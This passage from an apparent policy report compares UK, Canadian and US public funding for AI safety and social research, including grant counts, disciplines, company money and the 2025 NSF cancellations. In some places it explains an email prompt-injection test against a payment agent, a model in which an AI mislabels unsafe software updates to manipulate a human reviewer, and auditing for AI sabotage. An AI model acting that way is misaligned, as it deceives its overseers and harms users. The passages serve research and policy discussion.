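At least five of the 20 projects look like technical safety research, three on infrastructure security and two on how AI agents interact. If every project received the full £200,000, the other 15 received £3 million in total, just under a tenth of the £31 million that the two programmes offered together. This is nearly twice the share that American law reserved for ELSI, though nobody seems to have fixed the UK share in advance.

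Universities lead 17 of the projects. The other lead organisations are the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the company Newton's Tree and the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. King's College London is working with two companies, Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics. No trade union or patients' group leads a project, although some may be partners.

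Disciplines are harder to count, because the institute lists employers but not fields. At least four projects pair a lead from a technical field with one from a social or legal field. For example, Shoaib Ehsan, who works on computer vision, and Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, lead the project on locating people from photographs. Many other projects have only technical leads or only social or legal ones. The sociologist Gina Neff leads one of these, and computer scientists at Imperial College lead another, on confidential computing.

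### From computer agents to hard choices

Two Oxford projects show how broadly the word "systemic" can be applied. Adel Bibi's team studies AI agents that operate a computer for somebody, sending emails or making bank payments. In the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, Bibi describes plans to build new safety tests, find where attackers could get in, and work towards certifying the agents as safe. For example, a tester could hide an instruction in an email telling the agent to pay one person, then ask the agent to pay a bill from another. The work might have suited the Alignment Project equally well, since one of that fund's two goals is to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions.

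The second project starts from a philosophical problem. Ruth Chang, of Oxford's law faculty, has long argued that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good either. Suppose a benefit claimant can't decide between a training course and a part-time job. If the two were equally good, an extra £10 a week from the job would make it the better choice, but often the claimant would still be undecided.

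Software that gives every option a single score cannot represent this. If the job and the course both score 70, an extra £10 in pay lifts the job slightly above 70, and the software has to recommend it. Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes want to build an assistant that recognises hard choices and helps people structure them around their own priorities. In the claimant's case, it might ask what she wants her working life to be like in five years before suggesting anything. Because a philosopher's idea changes what the engineers build, the project is closer to ARIA's sociotechnical track than to most ELSI research.

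Two other projects fit the ordinary meaning of systemic safety better. Carl Macrae, at the University of Nottingham, is developing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. If an update made the claims sorter lose documents in one town, other towns with the same software would need to know before installing the update. At present, they might have to rely on a newspaper to find out. Neff's project at Queen Mary University of London is about the capabilities workplaces need to counter systemic risks. The institute's summary of the awards mentions AI risk training for union workers, which probably refers to this project. Such training could help caseworkers notice when they have stopped checking the sorter's decisions.

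### The second phase

In its first notice, *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), the UK government promised to invite "more substantial proposals" after Phase 1. In the same notice, the institute said it would judge Phase 1 mainly by whether it identified promising directions for larger grants and whether the researchers formed a shared understanding of systemic safety.

When the institute announced the 20 winners, it called the awards "seed grants" but did not mention a second phase. In August 2025 it encouraged unsuccessful applicants for the systemic safety grants to look for opportunities in the Alignment Project. This advice would have helped a team studying how AI agents cooperate, but not one studying hospital staff.

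The first test of success means little unless larger grants follow. A one-year grant of £200,000 might pay for one or two researchers and a pilot study. Macrae could design a reporting system in that time, but he would need longer to learn whether organisations used it and had fewer accidents as a result. The institute expected useful findings within 12 months. The descriptions by Bibi and Hawes date from the start of their grants, so they describe the teams' plans rather than their results.

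### What "multidisciplinary" means in the Alignment Project

According to *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, the institute's alignment team tries to turn gaps in alignment research into well-defined problems in existing fields, then pays experts in those fields who don't yet work on alignment. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the institute deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community underrates. If that is right, the grants have a good chance of funding work that would not otherwise happen, even without a formal test for this.

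CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation that helps pay for the project, lists 11 research areas. Nine are technical, such as cryptography, learning theory and interpretability, and the other two are economic theory and cognitive science. The list does not include sociology, law or political science, although the institute told applicants it would accept non-technical proposals on governance or international relations if they fitted its priorities.

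The UK AI Security Institute asks economists to treat an AI system as a strategic agent with its own aims. One problem in its *Economic Theory and Game Theory* is how to get useful information out of a system that is trying to manipulate its user. For this problem, the institute points to a model by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow.

An AI system checks 100 software updates, of which 30 are safe. A human reviewer knows that proportion but can't tell which ones are safe. She installs an update only if she thinks it is at least 50 per cent likely to be safe, while the AI system's objective is to get her to install as many as possible.

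- If the system calls every update safe, its reports tell her nothing, and she installs none.
- If it is honest, she installs 30.
- If it calls all 30 safe updates "safe", along with 30 of the 70 unsafe ones, then half of the 60 updates with that label really are safe. This just meets her standard, so she installs all 60.

The reviewer is fooled half the time even though she reasons perfectly and knows how the system behaves. If she insists on 90 per cent instead, the system can get only three unsafe updates approved, because 30/33 is about 91 per cent and 30/34 is about 88. She still approves every safe one. A real system would also make unintentional mistakes, so a stricter standard would block some safe updates as well. But the example shows why an economist might be able to help, because changing the reviewer's rule makes the office safer without changing the model's aims.

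Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, the Yale and MIT economists in the first cohort, work on problems of this type. They are also studying "memory design", since a developer can make an AI system forget things, which an employer can't do with an employee.

Psychologists get a different set of problems, because the people whose ratings train AI models have limited attention, biases and gaps in their knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* asks, among other things, whether giving more weight to confident raters would help. Suppose three people independently judge whether an answer is correct. One is right 90 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent. A majority vote is right in about 79 per cent of cases:

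(0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6) + (0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.792.

Following the best rater gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time. But if that rater is confident but no more accurate than the others, who are each right 60 per cent of the time, following her gives 60 per cent, while a majority vote would give about 65 per cent. So the method depends on how well people's confidence matches their accuracy, which needs to be tested in experiments with people.

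The institute also wants research on human auditors who look for rare signs of sabotage in a stream of work that is almost all fine. This is very close to the problem of the inattentive caseworkers. An alignment fund therefore covers at least one version of that problem, despite Dobbe's worry about separate funds.

It covers that version because the auditor is part of a method for controlling AI. A psychologist could win a grant to study how auditors stay alert, but a study of whether the welfare agency should use the sorter at all would be hard to fit into the agenda. "Multidisciplinary" in the Alignment Project therefore means that several disciplines work on a problem the institute has already chosen. That is a reasonable way to run an alignment fund, but it gives social scientists little influence over the choice of problems.

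Most of the projects that the institute and universities have described are mathematical or technical. Stanford's department of management science and engineering reports that Ben Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. A second Stanford project concerns what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. In a third, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

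### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the £12 million that new backers added in February 2026. It argues that AI companies are best placed to do alignment research that needs the newest models and enormous computing power, while independent researchers can explore theories that don't fit any company's plans. Those theories would matter most if today's methods stopped working. This is a good argument for outside research, and the companies do publish little on several important topics. Computing credits also let university researchers run experiments they could not otherwise afford.

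The money could still affect which projects win. OpenAI says its grant does not influence the selection process, and it joined after reviewers had assessed a large pool of proposals. But the rules let each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria". Both statements can be true, because the process already allowed for funders' preferences and did not have to change when OpenAI joined. Outsiders would need to see the scores to know how much those preferences mattered.

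Like the companies involved, some advisers have interests in the field. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the project's advisory board. The advisers guide the fund's general direction, but the published procedure gives them no role in choosing grants. The institute also told applicants that it would take conflicts of interest into account. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but they are a good reason to publish who made each decision.

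The two programmes also have different rules for publishing results. Systemic grantees own their work but must make every reasonable effort to publish it, and must release any software under an open-source licence unless UKRI agrees otherwise. In the Alignment Project, the institute decides on publication limits case by case, depending on who funds the project. Profit-making applicants may receive venture capital in return for a stake in their company, and the institute warns that such projects may raise commercial concerns about publication. A start-up with a good method for detecting deceptive models might prefer to sell it, even though the public would benefit most if every developer had it for free.

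Another risk is that company money shifts the balance of funding between the two kinds of research. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all joined the alignment fund, whereas the government named only public bodies and the Turing Institute as partners in the systemic programme. The original £15 million for alignment was already almost four times the maximum possible cost of the systemic awards. The new backers, some of them governments and charities, raised the alignment fund to nearly seven times that maximum. A government that looks for partners will find it easier to expand the research those partners want, even if it never decides that this research matters more.

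The institute also depends on some of these companies for access to the models it tests. These ties don't make the alignment grants bad value, because a company has little reason to interfere with a theorem about training methods, and company contributions made the fund larger. The risk of interference is greater for research that could embarrass a backer, such as a study of emotional dependence on its chatbot. Governments would do better to fund that kind of work without company money.

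### No second alignment round so far

In February 2026 the government promised a second round of alignment grants for the summer, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* repeated the promise. By August, however, the institute had written that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason on the project's website.

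The larger programme has also not continued as promised, at least for now. This makes it less likely that the institute simply lost interest in social research. It is also a problem for a fund meant to attract people from other fields, since it can't offer them the lasting support that ELSI's annual share provided.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Computer Weekly reported that the government announced a partnership with Anthropic at the same time.

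The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Kyle insisted that the AI Security Institute's work would not change. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said publicly that its focus had been on security "from the start", according to Fortune (2025).

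Hogarth's description fits the institute's tests of models for dangerous capabilities. It fits the systemic grants less well, because the government had launched them nine months earlier expressly to broaden the institute's remit. However, the institute's research areas after the change still included "societal resilience" (AI's effects on the economy and society) and "human influence" (manipulation and persuasion).

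The new remit can't have influenced the proposals for systemic safety grants, since applications closed in November 2024. According to the timetable in the UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants*, the institute was also due to choose the winners in January, a month before the announcement. The change matters more for later applicants. A study of claimants who hide instructions in uploaded letters would suit a security institute well. But researchers who wanted to test whether the sorter sends more second-language claimants to fraud investigators would probably have to seek funding elsewhere, however many people the error harmed, because their study would be about bias.

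### Responsible AI in UKRI's £1.6 billion strategy

UKRI plans to put over £1.6 billion into AI. Its 2026 strategic framework lists "responsible and trustworthy AI" as one of six priority areas, alongside new technology, AI for science, skills, adoption by business and public services, and computing infrastructure. UKRI promises to fund technical research on safety, explainability and reducing bias, as well as "social measures" for using AI responsibly. It wants regulated industries to be using demonstrably safe, fair and accountable AI systems by 2031.

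UKRI also intends to bring researchers, regulators and the organisations that use AI into joint programmes. This could give social researchers a partner with the power to make developers take their findings into account. ELSI grantees had such a partner, but ARIA's teams do not. UKRI will require some of the AI projects it funds to use particular tools or training for responsible development "where appropriate", which leaves officials plenty of discretion.

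On the ELSI model, a 5 per cent share of £1.6 billion would be £80 million, 20 times the maximum possible cost of the systemic awards. But the framework sets no budget for any of the six areas. UKRI has promised a delivery plan, but even if it includes a figure for responsible AI, that figure won't show how much Britain intends to spend on social research, because the heading also covers technical work on safety and bias.

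## Canada's separate grants for social scientists and for mixed teams

Britain ran two competitions on different subjects, both open to researchers from any discipline. Canada has also restricted who can apply. One call was open only to projects led by social scientists or humanities scholars, and another type of grant goes only to teams that mix disciplines.

The Canadian government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with 50 million Canadian dollars. It gave CIFAR $27 million of this to run a research programme. CIFAR is a research organisation that also helps fund Britain's Alignment Project.

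### Who runs the programme

The programme's co-directors are Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who works on security and privacy, and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists the nine other members of the council that advises CIFAR. Five are computer scientists or engineers, one, Geoffrey Rockwell, is a humanities scholar, and three work in management, partnerships or policy.

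According to the industry ministry's page (ISED's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*), CIFAR chooses the projects, and the government runs separate projects. CIFAR has less freedom to choose topics. When it took on the programme, it said it would support priorities the government institute identified (CIFAR, 2024), and an official of the National Research Council, a federal agency, sits on the advisory council. The institute has no regulatory power, so no company has to act on what the researchers find.

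According to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025), the co-directors set two limits at the start. They would not fund research on AI's environmental impacts, to save money for safety, and they would begin with known and emerging risks rather than threats to humanity's survival. The first limit leaves a gap, because developers have reported less about those impacts since 2023, as Reuel and colleagues found. The second limit had loosened by January 2026, when the programme's aims included preventing a loss of human control over AI systems, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026).

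### Ten grants in open competition

CIFAR announced its first ten Catalyst projects in June 2025. Each received $100,000 for one year, with support for up to two postdoctoral researchers, as Brooks (2025) reports in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*.

Computer scientists or software engineers lead eight of the ten projects. The chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik leads another, which will give automated chemistry laboratories a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, leads the last. She wants to use debates between AI agents to improve their reasoning about social norms.

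Most of the computer scientists study models, for example by automating the search for prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. But two of their projects depend heavily on users. Jackie Cheung and Jin Guo are asking programmers how they keep control of AI coding tools, and will involve them in designing new interfaces. Matthew Taylor is working with Brian McQuinn, who studies armed conflict, on CIPHER, a tool that combines AI with human experts to detect foreign disinformation. They plan to give it to civil society organisations around the world.

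One award went to Sheila McIlraith, who sits on the advisory council. Brooks does not mention how CIFAR handled the conflict of interest.

### Networks that have to build something

In November 2025, CIFAR gave two "Solution Networks" $700,000 each over two years. A network has two co-directors and up to four other members. CIFAR's general rules require at least one computer or data scientist, at least one expert in law, ethics or policy, and someone based where people will use the result.

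A 2026 call for up to three more networks goes further. Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* says that CIFAR will reject proposals that are solely technical or whose main goal is new knowledge. CIFAR would therefore reject a proposal for a better claims-sorting algorithm because it is solely technical, and a proposal to watch caseworkers for a year because its main goal is new knowledge. A team that used what it learned from the caseworkers to redesign their screens could qualify, if it could show that the sorter was advanced enough.

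One of the first two networks deals with Nigerian Pidgin English, which more than 140 million people speak. Language models often misclassify it as abuse, so its speakers' posts may be removed. The team includes three researchers at Nigerian universities, and a network of Nigerian citizens will help evaluate its data and the models. Canada's International Development Research Centre pays part of the cost.

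### Fake evidence in court

The other network is building a free, open-source tool to help courts spot evidence made or altered with AI. *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) names the network's co-directors as Ebrahim Bagheri, a computer scientist at Toronto, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer who also works in computer science at Waterloo. Two specialists in language models, Vered Shwartz and Yuntian Deng, joined them, along with the law professor Karen Eltis and Jacquelyn Burkell, who studies the social effects of technology. Mathias Lécuyer, another computer scientist and a member of the advisory council, joined later.

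Computer scientists can build a detector and measure its mistakes, while the lawyers know what the rules of evidence require and who would use the tool. Grossman wants it to work for people who represent themselves as well as for clerks and judges, according to Canadian Lawyer's *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*. She also wants it to identify when its results are uncertain. The University of Ottawa reports that the team will work closely with lawyers and judges, and CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content* describes a similar planned partnership, but neither names a court that has agreed to try the tool.

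In a separate study, *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested whether 136 members of the public and four AI models could tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. The test used 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food, and 1,200 imitations made with six image generators. People were right 64.8 per cent of the time, but did no better than chance on images from the two best generators. The AI models never called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9 per cent of the images from one of those two generators, Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

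Suppose a court receives 100 photographs, ten of them fakes from that generator. A detector with the models' record would catch at most one fake, and about 0.6 on average. About 9.5 per cent of the photographs it passed would still be fake, compared with 10 per cent before the test. A warning would be strong evidence that a photograph was fake, but a clean result would be almost no evidence that it was genuine. A litigant without a lawyer could easily take "no warning" to mean "genuine". Preventing that mistake depends partly on how the results are worded and what judges tell people about them, so the lawyers and Burkell have plenty to contribute.

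Tan and colleagues tested general-purpose models that are now about a year old, and a purpose-built detector may do much better. Grossman told the Canadian Press that two years would be enough for a basic working product but not a permanent solution, and that the team would need other funding afterwards (paNOW). She expects people in family court to use their phones and free programs, so even an imperfect tool could catch them. I'm less confident of this, because Google also offers its best image generator to the public.

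The network's first research output seems to be a collection of AI-generated documents, such as receipts and administrative records, for training and testing detectors. PulseAugur's *New datasets tackle AI-generated evidence in legal settings* lists 11 authors, including Bagheri, Shwartz and Deng, and the lawyers Grossman and Eltis. The joint authorship shows that both disciplines took part, but not how the lawyers changed the work. The tool does not seem to be public yet.

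### Eight grants for social scientists and humanities scholars

In October 2025 CIFAR opened a call, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, that required the main applicant to be an expert in the social sciences or humanities. It offered up to $70,000 a year for up to two years. The council and outside experts scored proposals on five criteria: societal impact (35 per cent), originality and significance (25), the applicants' research record (15), feasibility (15) and the mix of disciplines in the team (10). CIFAR also offered to introduce applicants to technical researchers.

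CIFAR had expected to fund up to six projects but funded eight, at a total cost of over $1 million. Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, describes them. Four are mainly experiments with people:

- Semra Sevi, a political scientist, will test whether a chatbot persuades voters more when they talk to it repeatedly. The design separates the effect of familiarity from that of messages tailored to the voter.
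- The psychologist Michael Inzlicht will study when a chatbot's apparent empathy leads people to trust bad medical advice.
- Jean-François Godbout's team will test how well AI corrects false beliefs in English and French.
- Seth Wynes and Sam Johnson will test whether a second AI system can protect public consultations from biased information supplied by the first.

Two of the others apply economic theory. Jesse Perla's team is working out how to certify AI for particular professional roles. Clemens Possnig's team wants to let communities steer a model's behaviour through methods such as quadratic voting, which reflect how strongly people feel. In quadratic voting, casting *n* votes on a question uses *n*² credits. People can cast more votes on the questions they care about most, but each extra vote on a question uses more credits than the last. Someone with 100 credits could cast ten votes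 on one question, or five on each of four.

In the remaining two projects, Matt Ratto and the computer scientist Zhijing Jin are trying to build knowledge of institutions into AI systems, and Victoria Lemieux is working with Indigenous partners to develop a model of AI governance.

The table compares these projects with the first ten. CIFAR lists people's affiliations rather than their disciplines, so the count of mixed teams is approximate.

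| | Open call, June 2025 | Reserved call, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 10 | 8 |
| Maximum for each project | $100,000 over one year | $140,000 over two years |
| Led from computer science or software engineering | 8 | 0 |
| Led from chemistry | 1 | 0 |
| Led from social science, law or humanities | 1 | 8 |
| Teams with both technical and social researchers | 1 | At least 4 |
| Teams that include a Canada CIFAR AI Chair | 10 | 2 |

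### A million dollars for alignment

CIFAR put $1 million into the Alignment Project in February 2026. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes the four Canadian projects being supported, all of them technical. Jin, who also works with Ratto, is using game theory to seek guarantees about groups of AI agents. Linglong Kong is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that misbehaves after release, and Bei Jiang is estimating failure rates too low for ordinary testing to reveal. Yonatan Kahn, a physicist, is using simulated particle data to study how AI learns.

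Each project receives $165,000 for a year, plus computing power, and may get a second year. That is more than twice the yearly maximum in the reserved call. Social research can also be expensive. Sevi has to survey a nationally representative sample of voters several times and pay staff on $70,000 a year.

In September 2026 the government put $150 million into technical research at Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, which is building a new kind of AI model (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). This is more than five times the budget of the CIFAR programme, and over 130 times the most that the eight social projects can receive.

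### Do social scientists need their own call?

A common argument for a separate call is that social scientists lose when technical reviewers compare them with computer scientists. Only one of the open call's ten winners came from social science or law, but whether this supports the argument depends on how many social scientists applied, which nobody outside CIFAR seems to know. A fair lottery among equally strong applicants would pick at most one social scientist about 10 per cent of the time if they made up a third of applicants, and about 74 per cent of the time if they made up a tenth.

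Another possible explanation is that social scientists missed out because they were outside CIFAR's usual network, whatever the reviewers thought of their methods. All ten teams included a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a researcher who already receives long-term funding from CIFAR, and most of the winning chairs are computer scientists. If this explanation is right, wider advertising might have helped almost as much as a reserved call.

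The reserved call removed computer scientists from the competition, but the same mostly technical council helped judge the proposals, which may have influenced which social scientists won. CIFAR particularly praised "qualitative, interpretive, and humanistic disciplines" in its call and invited work on the history of safety, yet most of the winners run experiments or build economic models. None of the eight summaries describes a historical study or long-term fieldwork. Perhaps few historians applied, or perhaps the council preferred familiar methods. A funder that wants interpretive research would do better to recruit reviewers who conduct such research.

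CIFAR gives a different reason for the call, which is to build a community of social scientists and humanities scholars who work on AI safety. That reason does not depend on showing that anyone was treated unfairly. CIFAR funded eight projects instead of six, which suggests that it received more good proposals than it had expected.

The awards suggest that separate calls do not keep the disciplines apart, at least within teams, although Dobbe fears this and it is the main objection to such calls. At least four of the eight reserved projects include a computer scientist, whereas only one of the ten open projects clearly pairs a technical researcher with a social one. The offer of introductions may have encouraged mixed teams, and so may the marks given for them. Those marks were only 10 per cent of the total, too few to exclude Inzlicht, who applied alone.

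His project also shows how disciplines that work separately can use the same term for different problems. Its summary uses "deceptive alignment" for a chatbot whose artificial care manipulates patients. In technical research, the term usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims so that they won't change it. Both problems are worth studying, but a reader searching for research on one could easily find research on the other.

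A reserved call does not put social scientists on technical projects. Someone who studies trust in AI could probably help Cheung and Guo with their programmers, but the open call gave them no reason to look for such a person. The rules for Solution Networks require both kinds of expertise, but they can't replace the reserved call because they exclude anyone who, like Sevi, mainly wants to find something out.

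A social scientist might have found money elsewhere, so CIFAR's grants may not always have funded research that would otherwise not have happened. Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC) already funds research on how AI affects democracy, privacy and work, according to its *Insight on Canadian priorities* (2026). CIFAR's criteria did not include whether a project could get SSHRC funding. CIFAR's grants probably add most when a project needs a computer scientist whom the applicant would not otherwise have met, which may be true of some of the mixed teams.

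The reserved call looks worthwhile. It costs at most $1.12 million, about 4 per cent of the $27 million, and it brought in people the open call had missed, for whatever reason. I would still give the mix of disciplines more weight in both calls, though the open one seems to need it more.

### What CIFAR counts

In its review of 2025, CIFAR reports $2.4 million in awards, 12 projects and more than 55 experts. The $2.4 million equals the combined funding for the ten Catalyst grants and two networks. These figures measure what went into the programme, not whether a court, a company or a ministry has changed anything as a result. In January 2026 it was too early to expect such changes, because the networks were two months old.

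The three examples Davidson picks from the review are also hard to connect to the totals. One is CIPHER, but neither list of awards includes the other two: a studio at the Montréal institute Mila that works on companion chatbots, and a comparison of 11 AI models by Toronto's Vector Institute. CIFAR may have paid for them separately.

The one-year Catalyst grants should have ended by now, but no evaluation of them seems to be public. Researchers funded through the reserved call must report their main findings and impacts to CIFAR after a year, around spring 2027, and again within 45 days of finishing. The call does not commit CIFAR to publishing those reports. CIFAR could already publish the number of applicants from each discipline, since it has the application forms.

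## American public funding before and after the cuts of 2025

Canada's Solution Networks must include both technical and social researchers. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American academic research, made a similar rule for a grant programme on responsible technology. That year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, opened an AI safety consortium of more than 200 organisations. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. By early June, NSF had cancelled more than 1,700 grants, and the government had removed the word "safety" from the name of the institute that ran the consortium.

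### A programme for mixed teams

NSF's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)* (2024), which set the rules for the programme of the same name, required teams to span disciplines and sectors. NSF wanted teams to combine fields such as computing, sociology, engineering and law, and universities to work with companies, public bodies, charities or community groups. Any of these partners could also apply themselves.

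There was no quota for either. Reviewers judged whether a team had the right mix for its goals, and applicants had to explain what each partner would contribute. Teams that wanted the largest grants also had to submit a plan for working together. For example, a university proposing a better system for sorting claims would have had to explain what the welfare agency and the claimants' charity would do, not just provide a letter of support from each.

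Five philanthropic funders, including the Ford Foundation, helped to pay. They could see proposals and anonymous reviews but took no part in the judging. This separation is stricter than in Britain's Alignment Project, where each funder may score applications by its own criteria. The foundations gave their money to NSF rather than directly to researchers, so it then depended on NSF's decisions.

In September 2024, as Jamison (2024), in *NSF Invests in Ethical Development of Emerging Technologies*, reported, the agency announced more than $18 million for 44 teams. The list of winners published by NSF shows that some of these "teams" are universities working on the same project:

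| Type of grant | Maximum | Awards | Separate projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | $75,000 | 9 | 9 |
| Planning grant | $300,000 | 21 | 20 |
| Three-year project | $1.5 million | 14 | 8 |

If every project received the maximum, 37 projects would cost $18.7 million, while 44 would cost about $28 million. The announced total therefore fits 37 projects much better. Twenty of the 37 have AI in their titles. The others cover subjects such as flooding, genetics and human waste.

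One of the three-year projects brings together Columbia, Georgetown, the University of Maryland and the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center to develop "participatory" privacy protections for AI training data. A hospital, for example, might want to train a model on its patients' records. Engineers can hide individual patients by adding random noise during training, but the noise usually makes the model less accurate, especially for rare diseases. Engineers can calculate how much accuracy is lost at each level of privacy, but they need patients' views to judge how much loss is acceptable, and a cancer centre can ask its patients.

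The research institute Data & Society won a planning grant to assess AI's environmental effects. AI companies report less on these effects than they once did, so the grant probably paid for work few others would have funded.

NSF opened a second ReDDDoT call in April 2025, the month it began cancelling grants. According to the University of Utah's *NSF Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)*, NSF still wanted teams from several disciplines and sectors, and AI was still one of three subjects. But one goal had changed from empowering communities "including economically disadvantaged and marginalized populations" in 2024 to empowering "all Americans". Sweetspot's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies* lists grants of $75,000 to $2 million. Applications closed in July 2025. No list of winners seems to be public, so it is unclear whether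 ReDDDoT still makes awards.

### What NSF cancelled

On 18 April 2025 NSF announced that it would end grants that did not match its priorities, such as those for work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and misinformation (NSF, 2025). Its general reasons were that it had to spend taxpayers' money efficiently and that its projects should not favour some groups of Americans over others. Researchers could not appeal. NSF argued that there was nothing to dispute because it was not accusing them of breaking any rule.

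Miller and Zimmer (2025), in *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards*, report that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting body, claimed $233 million in savings from the 402 grants terminated in the first wave. DOGE did not say how much of the grant money researchers had already spent, according to IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*. If researchers have already spent $400,000 of a $600,000 grant, ending it saves only $200,000.

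Four sources count how many of the cancelled grants came from NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences. FABBS's *NSF Terminates Grants and Dismantles Advisory Committees* and COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* (2025) come from associations that represent researchers in these fields. *NSF Summary* is by Grant Witness, a project that tracks cancellations. *An Analysis of Funding Patterns, Directorates, and Geographic Distribution* is a student analysis by Tarar, Zhou and Elzamzami (2025).

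| Count | Grants cancelled | From the social science directorate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FABBS, first wave | Over 406 | About 90 | 22% |
| Grant Witness, undated | 1,043 | 266 | 26% |
| COSSA, 21 May 2025 | 1,752 | 320 | 18% |
| Tarar and colleagues, December 2025 | 1,986 | 315 | 16% |

Social science grants are small, so they made up a lower share of the cancelled money than of the cancelled grants. COSSA counted $91 million out of $1.4 billion, or 6.7 per cent, which is still about twice the social science directorate's share of NSF's budget (roughly 3 per cent). Grant Witness counted only 85 cancellations in computer science, although that field's directorate is much larger. STEM education (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) lost far more than either field, with nearly two thirds of the cancelled money in May.

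### AI projects among the cuts

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, had three NSF grants. The agency cancelled the one for AI literacy, which she had thought was "totally safe", more than a year before it was due to end. Nobody gave her a specific reason, but she suspected it was the word "misinformation" in the project's abstract. She had been trying to correct people's misconceptions about AI. The Trump administration's own education department treats AI literacy as a priority.

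IBJ reports that a computer scientist studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information also lost a grant, as did researchers helping people to recognise deepfakes. Nobody seems to have published a full list of the cancelled AI projects. The computer science figure is a poor substitute because it includes research unrelated to AI and leaves out AI projects in other directorates.

ReDDDoT belongs to NSF's technology directorate, which lost 46 grants by Grant Witness' count. It is unclear whether any were ReDDDoT awards. One of the directorate's lost grants, "Diverse Internships in Semiconductor Careers", paid for internships in the semiconductor industry. In *Researchers Scramble Following NSF Grant Cuts* (Zhang, 2025), the grant's co-leader, Andrea Goforth, said that "diverse" referred mainly to the internships. At George Mason University, a laboratory laid off three researchers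 it had just hired to study how to interest students in quantum technology. The administration considers both semiconductors and quantum technology important, but working on them was not enough to protect a grant.

### Free speech as a reason for the cuts and against them

The government can reasonably argue that voters elect it partly to decide how to spend public money. It also makes a more specific argument about speech. If NSF pays for software that labels posts about vaccines as false, and social media companies use it to delete them, the state has helped to build the tool even though no official has censored anybody. If the software is wrong, or mostly catches one side's mistakes, public money has unfairly helped one side of a public debate. NSF therefore said it would not support research on combating misinformation that "could be used to infringe" on Americans' protected speech in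 favour of a preferred narrative.

The words "could be used" make this rule very broad. A company could use a deepfake detector to delete satire, even though a court could use the same detector to reject forged evidence. Drew Margolin of Cornell University lost a grant to study how people can respond to harassment and misinformation without moderators or regulators. He called this "a free speech way of addressing speech". The government's argument seems much weaker against his project, or Fiesler's, than against software that labels posts.

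Researchers also objected to how officials chose which grants to cancel. Eric Wustrow, an engineer who studies how to defeat internet censorship in China and Iran, asked whether they had just searched for certain words. NSF replied that it had no list of words to avoid. But that February it had reviewed grants containing words related to DEI, and many of the cancelled grants were on a list of 3,483 "questionable" projects that Senator Ted Cruz had compiled. Democrats in the House of Representatives found that Cruz's staff had misread scientific terms such as "biodiversity". In *I’m yet another victim of the Trump administration’s incompetence*, Crease (2025) describes how NSF cancelled and then restored his grant on relations between laboratories and their neighbours.

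Some of the surprising cancellations were consistent with the new rules. One cancelled project studied bird feeders, and the word "diversity" in its description referred only to birds. However, the researchers had also set out to recruit more disabled people and people of colour, as NSF had encouraged applicants to do for years. FABBS reports that officials asked some scientists to remove wording that the previous administration had encouraged them to add. Both administrations wanted grants to reflect their values, but only the new one cancelled hundreds of projects that were already under way.

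NSF also dissolved the outside committees that advised its social science and education directorates. This attracted less attention than the cancellations, but it removed one of the few formal ways social scientists could influence which questions the agency funds.

### Who got their money back

In June 2025 six University of California researchers sued on behalf of their colleagues, and a judge ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore the university's grants. The appeals court's decision, the Ninth Circuit's *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), divided the grants into two groups:

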